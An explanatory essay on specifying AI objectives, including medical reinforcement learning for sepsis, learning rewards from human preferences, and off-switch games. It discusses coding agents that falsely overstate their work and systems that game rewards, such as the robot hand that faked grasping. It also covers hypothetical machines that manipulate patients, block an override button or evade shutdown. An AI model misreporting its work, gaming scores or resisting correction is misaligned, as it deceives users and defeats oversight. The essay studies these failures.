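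Reports from ordinary work have similar faults. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. It also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users objected, and 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent added four items to a project's to-do list of six but reported the new total as 14. When the user questioned the number, the agent corrected it in the conversation and in the project's status file. If the user hadn't noticed, the next agent might have started from a wrong record.

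*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' accounts of failures, 679 of which (10.3%) describe an agent misreporting its own actions. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers by AI research agents and distinguishes numbers that no experiment produced from real numbers that the agent credited to the wrong experiment. A check that only looked for each number somewhere in the record would catch the invented numbers but miss the misattributed ones.

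These counts don't identify a cause. Training may have rewarded reports that sounded successful, or the agents may have lost track of what they had done. Smyth and colleagues deliberately defined overclaiming without reference to intent.

Better checking is possible where a full record exists. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares a report with the record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Developers could use such a detector as a reward, but on its own it would score only whether the report's claims are true. An agent could then do best by reporting that it had opened a file and leaving out the failed tests.

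### A quieter day

So far the assistant has only chosen what to write, but it can also change the woman's calendar. If the page has room for ten events, an accurate entry about a day with 20 events scores at most 6.7 under the formula of Jhaveri and colleagues. If the assistant turns down enough invitations to leave her with ten events, an accurate entry of the same length scores 10, because less has happened to her and the page can hold all of it.

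Researchers have trained systems to prefer predictable surroundings, though no experiment here has tested a diary machine. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) gave simulated agents a higher reward the more closely each new situation resembled those they had already met. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the agent's own continually updated model assigned to the new situation, so a probability of one half gave a reward of −0.69 and a probability of 1% gave −4.6. With no other reward, the agents learned to clear rows in Tetris, avoid damage in the shooting game Doom and keep a simulated human figure from falling over. The researchers illustrate the idea with a robot that builds a shelter because conditions inside stay the same.

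In these games, a player would also want order. Berseth and colleagues note that an agent may find a trivial way to keep things predictable in an environment where nothing disruptive happens unless it acts. In the diary example, the woman would do this by staying at home.

Taking away access to the calendar removes the assistant's most obvious way to influence her plans, but it could still write diary entries that make evenings in sound delightful and parties sound tiring. Rewarding the number of events covered, rather than the share, reverses the incentive, so the assistant would do best by filling the calendar and, if entries have no length limit, writing very long ones. Ideally the score would compare the entry with the day she would have had without the assistant, but nobody can observe that day.

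### What the journal is for

These repairs all describe the page or the day, but none includes the reason for keeping a journal. That purpose determines how much each of the 20 events matters. If the diary is for memory, the brother's call comes first. If it is for her medical care, the dizzy spell comes first, along with the skipped breakfast, which was one of the 17 trivial events. A log meant to hold her accountable to her employer would need the time she left work, also one of the 17, but not the wedding.

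Knowing the journal's purpose also helps the designer choose better tests, although they are harder to run. For a diary kept for memory, the designer could ask its owner five years later whether the entry helps her remember the day, but the reward would arrive far too late to train on. Asking fixed questions the next morning would be quicker, but the machine would learn to write answers to those questions. A record kept for medical care should help the next doctor choose the right treatment, but that choice depends on many things besides the record. A log kept for accountability has to let readers catch the writer's mistakes, so the evidence can't all come from the writer.

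Reflection is the hardest purpose to score. Someone who keeps a diary to think through an argument gets much of the benefit from finding the words herself. If the machine wrote exactly the page she would have written, any score based only on the text would be the same in both cases, even though she would have done the thinking in only one of them.

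## A worked case: telling a machine to preserve life

Nearly everyone agrees that preserving life is good, and a death is a definite event that hospitals record. To turn this goal into an objective, a designer still has to decide whose lives count, when to count them, and what the machine may do to people to keep them alive.

Suppose a hospital puts a machine in charge of treatment and scores it on preserving life. The hospital and its figures are invented, and the example assumes the machine does whatever would score best.

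### Lives, years and healthy years

If the score is the share of patients who survive, the machine can raise it by turning away the sickest. Suppose 90 people each have a 99% chance of surviving with treatment and another ten have a 50% chance. Treating all of them gives an expected survival rate of 94.1%, and refusing the ten raises it to 99%. The designer can remove this incentive by counting everyone in the town, not just patients. But if the score is the number of people alive, a birth offsets a death, and encouraging large families may raise the score more than treating the old.

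Counting lives and counting years can also lead to opposite decisions. Suppose there is enough of a scarce drug to save either five people aged 90, who would each live one more year, or four people aged 20, who would each live 60 more. A machine that counts lives would save the five, while one that counts years would save the four, because together they would live 240 more years, compared with 5 for the older group. The machine that counts years would hardly ever give a scarce treatment to an old person.

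Neither count depends on the patient's condition, so both favour keeping a permanently unconscious patient on a ventilator for as long as possible. Health economists allow for quality of life with the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year in poorer health usually falls in between. One way to set the weight is to ask people how many years of full health would be as good as ten years with the condition. If they answer seven, the weight is 0.7. A machine that maximised QALYs would give lower priority to a patient with a lasting disability than to an otherwise similar patient without one, because at a weight of 0.7, ten more years for the disabled patient would count as only seven. Critics of the measure regard this as discrimination.

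The date of the count matters too. With treatment A, 70% of patients are alive after 90 days and 40% after a year. With treatment B, the figures are 65% and 60%. The machine receives +100 for each survivor and −100 for each death, so A's average score at 90 days is 70 − 30 = 40.

| What the designer counts | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Survival score at 90 days | 40 | 30 |
| Survival score at one year | −20 | 20 |
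| Average years lived in the first year | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Average QALYs in the first year | 0.56 | 0.47 |

If deaths occur at a steady rate within each period, as the third row assumes, A has more survivors until day 145 and B has more afterwards. The last row also assumes that B leaves its patients weaker, with a quality weight of 0.7 compared with 0.9 for A. Each row correctly scores a different goal, and the better treatment changes twice between the top of the table and the bottom.

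### Keeping people alive against their will

A patient may refuse a ventilator because she would rather die at home. Her refusal lowers her chance of survival, so the best-scoring policy overrides it. If the machine needs her signature, the best-scoring policy is to describe the ventilator in whatever way makes her most likely to sign. To prevent this, the designer would need a test of whether she had understood the choice and made it freely.

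A treatment can increase the immediate risk of death but reduce it in the long run. Suppose an operation kills 3% of patients immediately but cures a disease that would otherwise kill 2% of them each year. Ignoring other causes of death, 97% of those who have the operation are alive after ten years, compared with 82% of those who don't. A machine scored on survival at 30 days would never operate, because the operation lowers survival over that period.

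If the machine had influence outside the hospital, it could prevent many deaths by confining people. Someone who stays indoors won't drown in the sea or die in a road accident. A complete ban on confinement would be too broad, since hospitals sometimes restrain delirious patients and quarantine can stop an epidemic. The designer therefore has to say how much liberty a given reduction in risk is worth.

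Counting survivors on a fixed date also rewards the machine for prolonging death. If the date is day 90, the machine loses 100 points when a patient dies on day 89 and gains 100 when she dies on day 91. It would use any treatment that might keep a dying patient alive past the date, however painful, and would gain nothing by caring for her afterwards.

### The AI Clinician

Researchers have used a survival score of this kind for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and often with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

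*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) applied reinforcement learning to these decisions. The program, the AI Clinician, could not experiment on patients, so it learned from hospital records. The team built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals.

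The records included 48 facts and measurements for each patient, in four-hour steps. The team sorted these into 750 groups of similar readings, which served as the states. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. For every state and action, the team counted how often patients had moved to each of the other states. These frequencies served as a simulated patient, and an algorithm calculated the policy with the highest expected return in the simulation.

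The reward was zero until the end of a patient's record. It was then +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. The discount factor was 0.99 for each four-hour step.

On the test hospitals, the team estimated a median value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy and 56.9 for the doctors' policy. The program recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses it recommended. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that its choices were on average reliably better than those of human clinicians, but they called for clinical trials.

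### What the survival score left out

In the Boston records, 7.4% of patients died in intensive care, 11.3% died before leaving hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days. Two in five of the deaths within 90 days therefore happened after discharge, and a score based on hospital deaths would have counted those patients as successes. The test hospitals had no 90-day figures, so the team had to use hospital deaths there. A policy trained on that measure could improve its score by discharging patients who were about to die. Zhao (2026) writes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that length of stay has a similar fault as a reward, because it can favour sending patients home too early.

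The team excluded patients whose treatment the doctors appeared to have withdrawn, defined as those who had received vasopressors, were no longer on them by the end of the recorded period and died within 24 hours. These doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival, so their decisions would have been misleading examples for a program meant to do so. The exclusion was reasonable given the objective, but it also removed cases in which people had decided that prolonging life was the wrong goal.

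Discounting adds a small incentive to delay death. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying a simulated death by three days, or 18 steps, reduces its penalty from 100 to about 83. With a factor of 0.95, the penalty would fall to about 40. The team chose 0.99 so that late deaths would count almost as much as early ones.

The main dispute about the objective was over short-term rewards. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) objected that the program received no reward for restoring a patient's blood pressure. Fluids and vasopressors act quickly on blood pressure but do not treat the infection itself. Jeter and colleagues argued that without this reward, the program could fail to learn what the drugs are for and might give vasopressors to patients who didn't need them.

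Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that earlier trials had found treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but worsened survival. They wrote that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good". A reward for blood pressure would have treated a means as an end. It is also unclear which blood pressure to reward. Doctors have traditionally aimed for an average of at least 65 millimetres of mercury, but *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a discussion of safety that uses the AI Clinician as its example, describes growing evidence that no single target suits every patient.

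Komorowski and colleagues have the better case on this point. A survival reward gives the program less to learn from, but it doesn't reward the program for good readings in a patient who later dies. Jeter and colleagues' stronger criticisms concern the records and the method of evaluation.

### What the records could not teach

A sound objective can still produce a dangerous policy if the data lack the right comparisons. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's developers, trained their own sepsis policies on 19,275 patients from the same Boston database. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because almost none had gone untreated,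 the records held no evidence that withholding treatment was worse, and the algorithm chose the option with no recorded bad results.

The AI Clinician had some protection against this because its developers excluded changes of state that appeared fewer than five times in the records. They later reported that in 513 of its 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, nearly a third, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less.

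Limiting the available actions can also distort a policy. When Gottesman and colleagues let a program decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors had. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

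The learned policy also depends on how the program summarises its patients. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups with a standard method that starts from a random point. They then repeated the process from different starting points, keeping the patients and the survival reward the same throughout. The resulting policies recommended the same treatment as the first one only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%.

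Jeter and colleagues found a related problem in the AI Clinician's four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure drops sharply, a doctor may give a vasopressor that restores it within minutes. The summary for those four hours can then show a normal pressure and a dose of vasopressor, and a program might learn from this to give the drug to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it a first compromise with the available data.

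A policy learned in intensive care may also be impossible to use elsewhere. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in health care, describes an attempt to apply the AI Clinician in emergency departments, where fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour.

### Grading a policy that nobody has followed

To find out how well a new policy works, researchers would normally use it on patients. Without doing so, they have to estimate its value from patients whom doctors treated in their own way. The AI Clinician's developers used a form of importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the new policy. Each patient's weight is the product, over all steps, of

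(probability of the treatment under the new policy) / (probability of the treatment under the doctors' policy)

Suppose the new policy always gives one particular dose, and doctors gave that dose half the time. Each step where the doctor's dose matches the policy's doubles the patient's weight, and one mismatch reduces it to zero. Over 14 steps, about the average length of a record in Boston, a patient has a one in 16,384 chance of matching throughout. Even 79,073 admissions would contain only about five such patients, and the estimate would depend entirely on what happened to them.

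Komorowski and colleagues softened this by pretending that the program gave its preferred treatment 99% of the time and chose something else 1% of the time. Patients whose doctors departed from its advice still counted, but only slightly. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 treatments, one departure makes a patient count about 1/2,400 as much as an otherwise comparable patient whose doctors followed the advice.

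Jeter and colleagues saw a warning sign in the published results, where a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone scored higher than the doctors' policy in most of the team's 500 models. Komorowski and colleagues explained that the estimate for this policy came only from patients who had received neither treatment, and those were the healthiest. They denied that the same bias explained the AI Clinician's score, since the program recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave.

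That reply doesn't remove the doubt, because the program's score still came mainly from patients whose doctors happened to agree with it. These may have been patients with straightforward illnesses. The size of the claimed improvement also counts against it. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough formula for converting between a policy's value and mortality m, for a record of T steps:

value = γ^T × 100 × (1 − 2m)

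With γ = 0.99, T = 14 and the 16.4% hospital mortality in the test data, the formula gives about 58, close to the 56.9 reported for the doctors. The AI Clinician's 84.5 would mean a mortality of between 1% and 2%. Even with no discounting, it would mean about 8%, half the actual rate. Changing the doses of two familiar drugs is unlikely to achieve either reduction in a disease for which, the 2018 paper notes, a decade or more of attempts to develop new treatments had failed to reduce mortality.

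Gottesman and colleagues compared several such estimators on their own policies. Some gave results whose spread exceeded the possible range of −100 to +100 by many orders of magnitude. One of the steadier estimators scored the learned policy higher than the doctors, but another showed no clear advantage.

Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the method and found a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their program recommended no treatment. This is weaker evidence because they showed only one patient's record and had trained a different program, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both kinds of drug.

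### Rewards for organs and the timing of vasopressin

Later researchers added the intermediate rewards that the AI Clinician lacked. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, built a reward from indicators in treatment guidelines and factors that contribute to death. Others have used the SOFA score, which rates the failure of each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, for a total of up to 24. *TECM* (2025), a study of the blood-thinning drug heparin, uses a continuous version of the score.

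The most prominent recent study concerns vasopressin, a second vasopressor that doctors may add when norepinephrine, the usual first choice, isn't enough. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a program on data from 3,608 patients to decide each hour whether to start it. The reward was a weighted combination of death in hospital, blood pressure, SOFA score, norepinephrine dose and blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen.

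The program would have given vasopressin to 87% of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals, while doctors gave it to 31%. It would also usually have started the drug earlier and while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. When doctors' decisions matched the program's, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower, after adjusting for recorded differences between patients.

The reward gives a reason to doubt the 87%. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so it can improve two of the five parts of the reward whether or not it helps anyone survive. It may improve a third part, because the original SOFA score counts the dose of norepinephrine but not the dose of vasopressin. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin did not find a significant reduction in deaths.

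Kalimouttou and colleagues tested how much their finding depended on such choices. The link with lower mortality was no longer statistically significant when they gave all five parts of the reward equal weight or when they used two-hour steps. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 weakened the link enough that the data were compatible with no effect. A true benefit could also disappear in these tests if the altered reward produced a worse policy. But nobody can derive the correct weights from the records, because the weights express how much a better reading is worth compared with a life. Zhao argues that studies should report such tests as a main result, because large changes in the policy after small changes in the reward indicate a problem with the specification.

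Because the study also relied on hospital records, an unrecorded difference between patients could account for the whole result if it were moderately associated with both the treatment and the risk of death. The source of the infection, which the researchers did not have, could be one such difference. They also had no information on how well survivors could think or function after leaving hospital. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

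A randomised trial would remove much of this doubt, because chance would decide which patients received the recommended treatment. It would not fix the objective, since a trial that counts deaths in hospital misses the same outcomes as a reward that counts them. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the vasopressin researchers plan to use their program in real clinical settings. Evidence from clinical use remains scarce for other programs. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists many programs that their developers had evaluated only on past records, and Zhao's review, from September 2026, finds many learned policies but little evidence from using them in care.

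*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, an experiment reported in October 2026, gave critical-care physicians sepsis cases with AI advice and compared their choices with experts' ratings. This kind of study can measure how advice changes decisions, but not whether patients live longer. One case was a cancer patient who had refused resuscitation and intubation and wanted to get home, an outcome that a survival score does not reward.

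### The burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) used an imaginary rescue to argue that no short description of such a goal is safe. Someone in a wheelchair is outside a burning building, and their mother is trapped inside. The person has an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified result occurs. It has no intelligence and can't understand English, so the user identifies the mother with a photograph and sets the device to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building.

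The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which scores very well. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user wanted her alive, uninjured and not terrified, and would not have accepted unlimited harm to other people. Each added rule records a judgement about one kind of future, and nobody can list all the futures in advance. Yudkowsky concludes that a safe wish can't be smaller than "an entire human morality". In a note added in 2024, he stressed that the argument concerns how complex human values are, not whether an AI could understand them.

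The conclusion depends on how strongly the device favours distance. Suppose that without the device, there would be a 10% chance that firefighters rescue the mother and a one in a million chance that an explosion throws her clear. The explosion becomes as likely as the rescue only if the user's rule favours the greater distance by 100,000 to 1. With a mild preference for distance, the device would mostly produce ordinary rescues.

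### Who can overrule the score

Medicine has never had a complete statement of human values, and it already works with measures known to be imperfect. For example, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence compares treatments by their cost per QALY when it advises the health service on what to fund. Its committees also hear from patients and doctors, and can consider what the calculation misses. A doctor can then depart from the recommendation, and a patient can refuse the treatment. Since people can reject a bad result at each stage, the measure doesn't have to be right in every case.

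A committee also usually compares only a few treatments, which researchers have already tested on people. Because it doesn't search every possible action for the one that produces the most QALYs, it is unlikely to find a strange policy that exploits the measure's faults.

The device in Yudkowsky's story has an Emergency Regret Button, which lets the user overrule it. The device gives a huge negative score to any future in which the user presses the button. This is meant to keep the device from doing anything the user would regret, but the device also avoids the negative score if the user can't reach the button. In the story, a burning beam falls on the user before they can press it. A hospital would create the same incentive if it penalised its machine whenever a doctor rejected a recommendation. The machine could avoid the penalty by giving better advice, or by presenting bad advice so persuasively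 that nobody questioned it.

Even without such a penalty, people may not correct a machine reliably. Zhao points out that doctors can accept, change, delay or ignore a recommendation, so researchers need to test the doctor and the program together. Doctors may trust a program too much, or stop paying attention if it interrupts them too often. Zhao also argues against relying on large penalties alone to enforce absolute limits, because a large enough gain could outweigh them. For the cancer patient, a fixed rule could prevent the machine from ordering intubation, regardless of the effect on her survival. The rule would not account for her wish to go home, and a doctor who knew of that wish would still need the authority to set the machine's advice aside.

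## Learning the objective from people instead of writing it

People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define. A doctor who knows that a cancer patient wants to go home can tell which of two treatment plans suits her better, although no survival score includes that wish. Researchers have therefore tried to learn the objective from people's choices, orders and written instructions. The designer no longer has to write a formula, but somebody still has to judge the behaviour, and the search then selects for whatever that judge rates highly.

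### Nine hundred choices and a backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs without giving them a written reward. They wanted a method for tasks that people can judge but can't demonstrate, such as moving a robot whose body is nothing like a human's. Training needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is far too much for a person to score, so they trained a reward model to predict people's judgements and used its predictions as the reward.

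Three processes run at the same time. The first uses a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to adjust the policy to increase the predicted reward. The second shows a person pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The third fits the reward model to all the choices collected so far.

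The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum of these numbers. If clips A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

This is the logistic choice formula. Chess players use a similar rule, the Elo system, to turn a difference in ratings into a chance of winning. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the formula gives A an 88% chance of being chosen. Only the difference matters, so scores of 13 and 11 would give the same result.

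Training fits the model by minimising the sum of −ln(P) over all the comparisons, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, −ln(P) is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if she picks B. Each update raises the predicted rewards in the chosen clip and lowers those in the other, in proportion to 1 − P, so the unexpected choice of B moves the scores about seven times as far as the expected choice of A. The team also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. This assumption keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

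The method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks with 700 human comparisons per task, although each human-feedback result came from a single run. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The method never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it beat a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car.

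The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward, using about 900 choices that took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. That reward worked, but they thought the resulting flip was much less elegant.

### A hand in front of the camera

A reward model learned from comparisons predicts how people judge what they see. In one of OpenAI's tasks, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. This improved the evaluators' view but left the learning method unchanged. The fix depended on someone first noticing that the hand was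 empty, and a better view would not help with a fault that people can't recognise when they see it.

The reward model also has to be updated as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the comparisons covered only the behaviour of an untrained system. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they repeated the same rally endlessly. If people keep comparing clips throughout training, they see these rallies and can prefer something else. Even then, enough optimisation against the reward model can raise the predicted reward while the true quality falls, as in the over-optimisation curves of Gao and colleagues.

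Comparisons remove most of the difficulty of writing an objective for a task like the backflip, since anyone can recognise a backflip and a one-second clip shows nearly all of it. They help much less with a medical note or a large computer program, where the judge may miss the most important error.

### Ice cream, vegetables and the top of the ladder

Choices can mislead a reward model even when people see everything and make no mistakes. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy them, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but if she eats them only for her health, it would do better to find her a healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues, whose three-state example showed how a small reward for a means can trap a system, use this choice to explain a fault in the standard method.

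The logistic formula above counts only the rewards inside each clip, but a person may also consider where each clip leads. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the value of the clip's final state, which covers the rewards still to come. Take two clips that start in the same state s and show one step each, to state x in the first and state y in the second. If r is the true reward and V the value, the person's choice depends on

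[r(s) + V(x)] − [r(s) + V(y)] = V(x) − V(y)

The reward model has to explain the same choice with its own learned reward, r̂:

[r̂(s) + r̂(x)] − [r̂(s) + r̂(y)] = r̂(x) − r̂(y)

The two differences match only if the learned reward r̂ tracks the value V. Marklund and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, r̂ equals V plus a constant. The learned reward captures what people expect to lead to good results rather than what they value in itself.

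In the three-state example, the means state therefore gets a higher learned reward than the common state, and the best policy under that reward never leaves the means state. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value, and the system can still get stuck.

Something similar seems to have happened in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The reward model gave high rewards for climbing the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues base this diagnosis on a video of the agent and its predicted reward, so it is plausible but not proven.

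People's habit of rewarding progress also produced the good result in Enduro. It speeds up learning as long as progress leads to the goal, but the system can get stuck if it can earn the reward for progress without going further. The theorem also assumes that people judge the future correctly. If they are wrong about what leads to good results, the learned reward includes their mistakes. A reward model could in principle estimate reward and value separately, but Marklund and colleagues suspect that separating them perfectly may be too difficult.

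### Lava on a map of lawns

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) lets the designer write a reward but treats it only as evidence of the intended goal. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects it to encounter only lawns and paths, so she never thinks about lava. A robot that optimizes her reward as written will cross lava if that route is shorter.

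Inverse reward design starts from the assumption that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. For any candidate true reward, the probability that she would write a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in that environment)

where β expresses how good she is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to work out which true rewards would make her written one a sensible choice. On a map with no lava, a goal that forbids lava and a goal that welcomes it lead to the same behaviour. What she wrote therefore provides no information about lava, and both goals remain possible.

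This uncertainty does not by itself make the robot careful. In a hypothetical example, the robot can either cross one lava cell and take four ordinary steps, or go around the lava in eight ordinary steps. Each ordinary step has a reward of −1, and the lava cell's reward is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10.

| Value of the lava cell | Through it | Round it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
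| +10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average reward goes through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot compare the worst cases instead, which are −14 for going through the lava and −8 for going round, so it would go round. In their simulations, this reliably kept the robot off the lava when it had a direct signal for each type of terrain. It also worked when the robot received only 50 raw measurements per cell and the designer had built no lava detector. It worked much less well when the reward depended on a program that sorted terrain into the known types, because the robot had only the sorted results to reason from and found it harder to work out where the reward was uncertain.

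The same caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential. The method also fails if none of the candidate rewards comes close to the true one. For example, if the robot's only information about terrain is the amounts of red, green and blue in it, a weighted sum of the three is unlikely to separate safe terrain from unsafe.

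Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that designers' errors are random, and they leave systematic errors to future work. But most participants in the Hungry Thirsty study made the same error of scoring each state separately. A method that expects random errors could misread a reward that contains a systematic one.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes reward design easier by letting the designer write a separate reward for each training environment, rather than a single formula that works in all of them. The method treats these rewards as independent evidence about one true goal. If none of the environments contains lava, however, the rewards provide no evidence about whether the robot should avoid it.

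Inverse reward design protects against situations the designer never considered, as long as the robot has an accurate record of the ones she did consider. It doesn't correct a reward that was already wrong for the situations she considered.

### The off-switch game

A machine can also keep learning the goal while it works. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without any extra reward for either.

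*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is then worth 2 on average. If the person always allows a good action and stops a bad one, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does better by waiting, although nobody has programmed it to obey. If the estimated chance of a good action rises to 99%, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so the advantage of waiting shrinks from 4 to 0.1, and at 100% it disappears.

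People also make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, and the robot's estimate that the action is good is p, then waiting is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). Waiting is better than acting only if

e < 1 − p

Consulting a person helps the robot only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 99% sure gains nothing by consulting someone who is wrong 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model in which people err mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also states that a robot has less incentive to accept being switched off when it is too certain of an irrational person's wishes.

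This is sometimes the right result. An autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. But the calculation uses the robot's own estimates of p and e, and a robot with bad estimates would also stop a competent adult from switching it off.

### When deference fades or fails

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders. It obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. If she sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model of her is accurate, this serves her better than blind obedience. But if the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more than it needs to but still ends up doing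 better than a blindly obedient one.

Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few, and they propose a test for missing ones. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each order, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether those preferences would have led it to the same action. If they often fail to, its model is probably missing a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. The test worked in simulations, but the preferences were randomly generated, so the results are weak evidence of how many features a model of a real person would need.

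*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a robot's reason to defer to a person. A risky action is worth 2 to the person half the time and −50 the rest of the time, while a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward formula, so it scores the bad case as +54. This robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because it scores both cases higher than the safe action. The resulting harm occurs in 5% of all games, for an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the person can gain in the others.

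Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot treats the order to shut down only as information about the person's preferences, because the robot scores the risky action highly under either preference. With a switch that always works, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average gain of 0.9. But if the robot has a way to avoid the switch, the faulty version uses it. If the robot is rewarded for shutting down, even a sound robot may shut itself down to get the reward. Carey objects that people need an off switch most when the designer has made a mistake, while the argument for deference depends on the assumption that the designer hasn't made one.

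A correct list of possible goals isn't enough either. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, adding a block at the side is the only good move for the shape the person wants. For the other shape, adding a block on top is just as good as adding one at the side.

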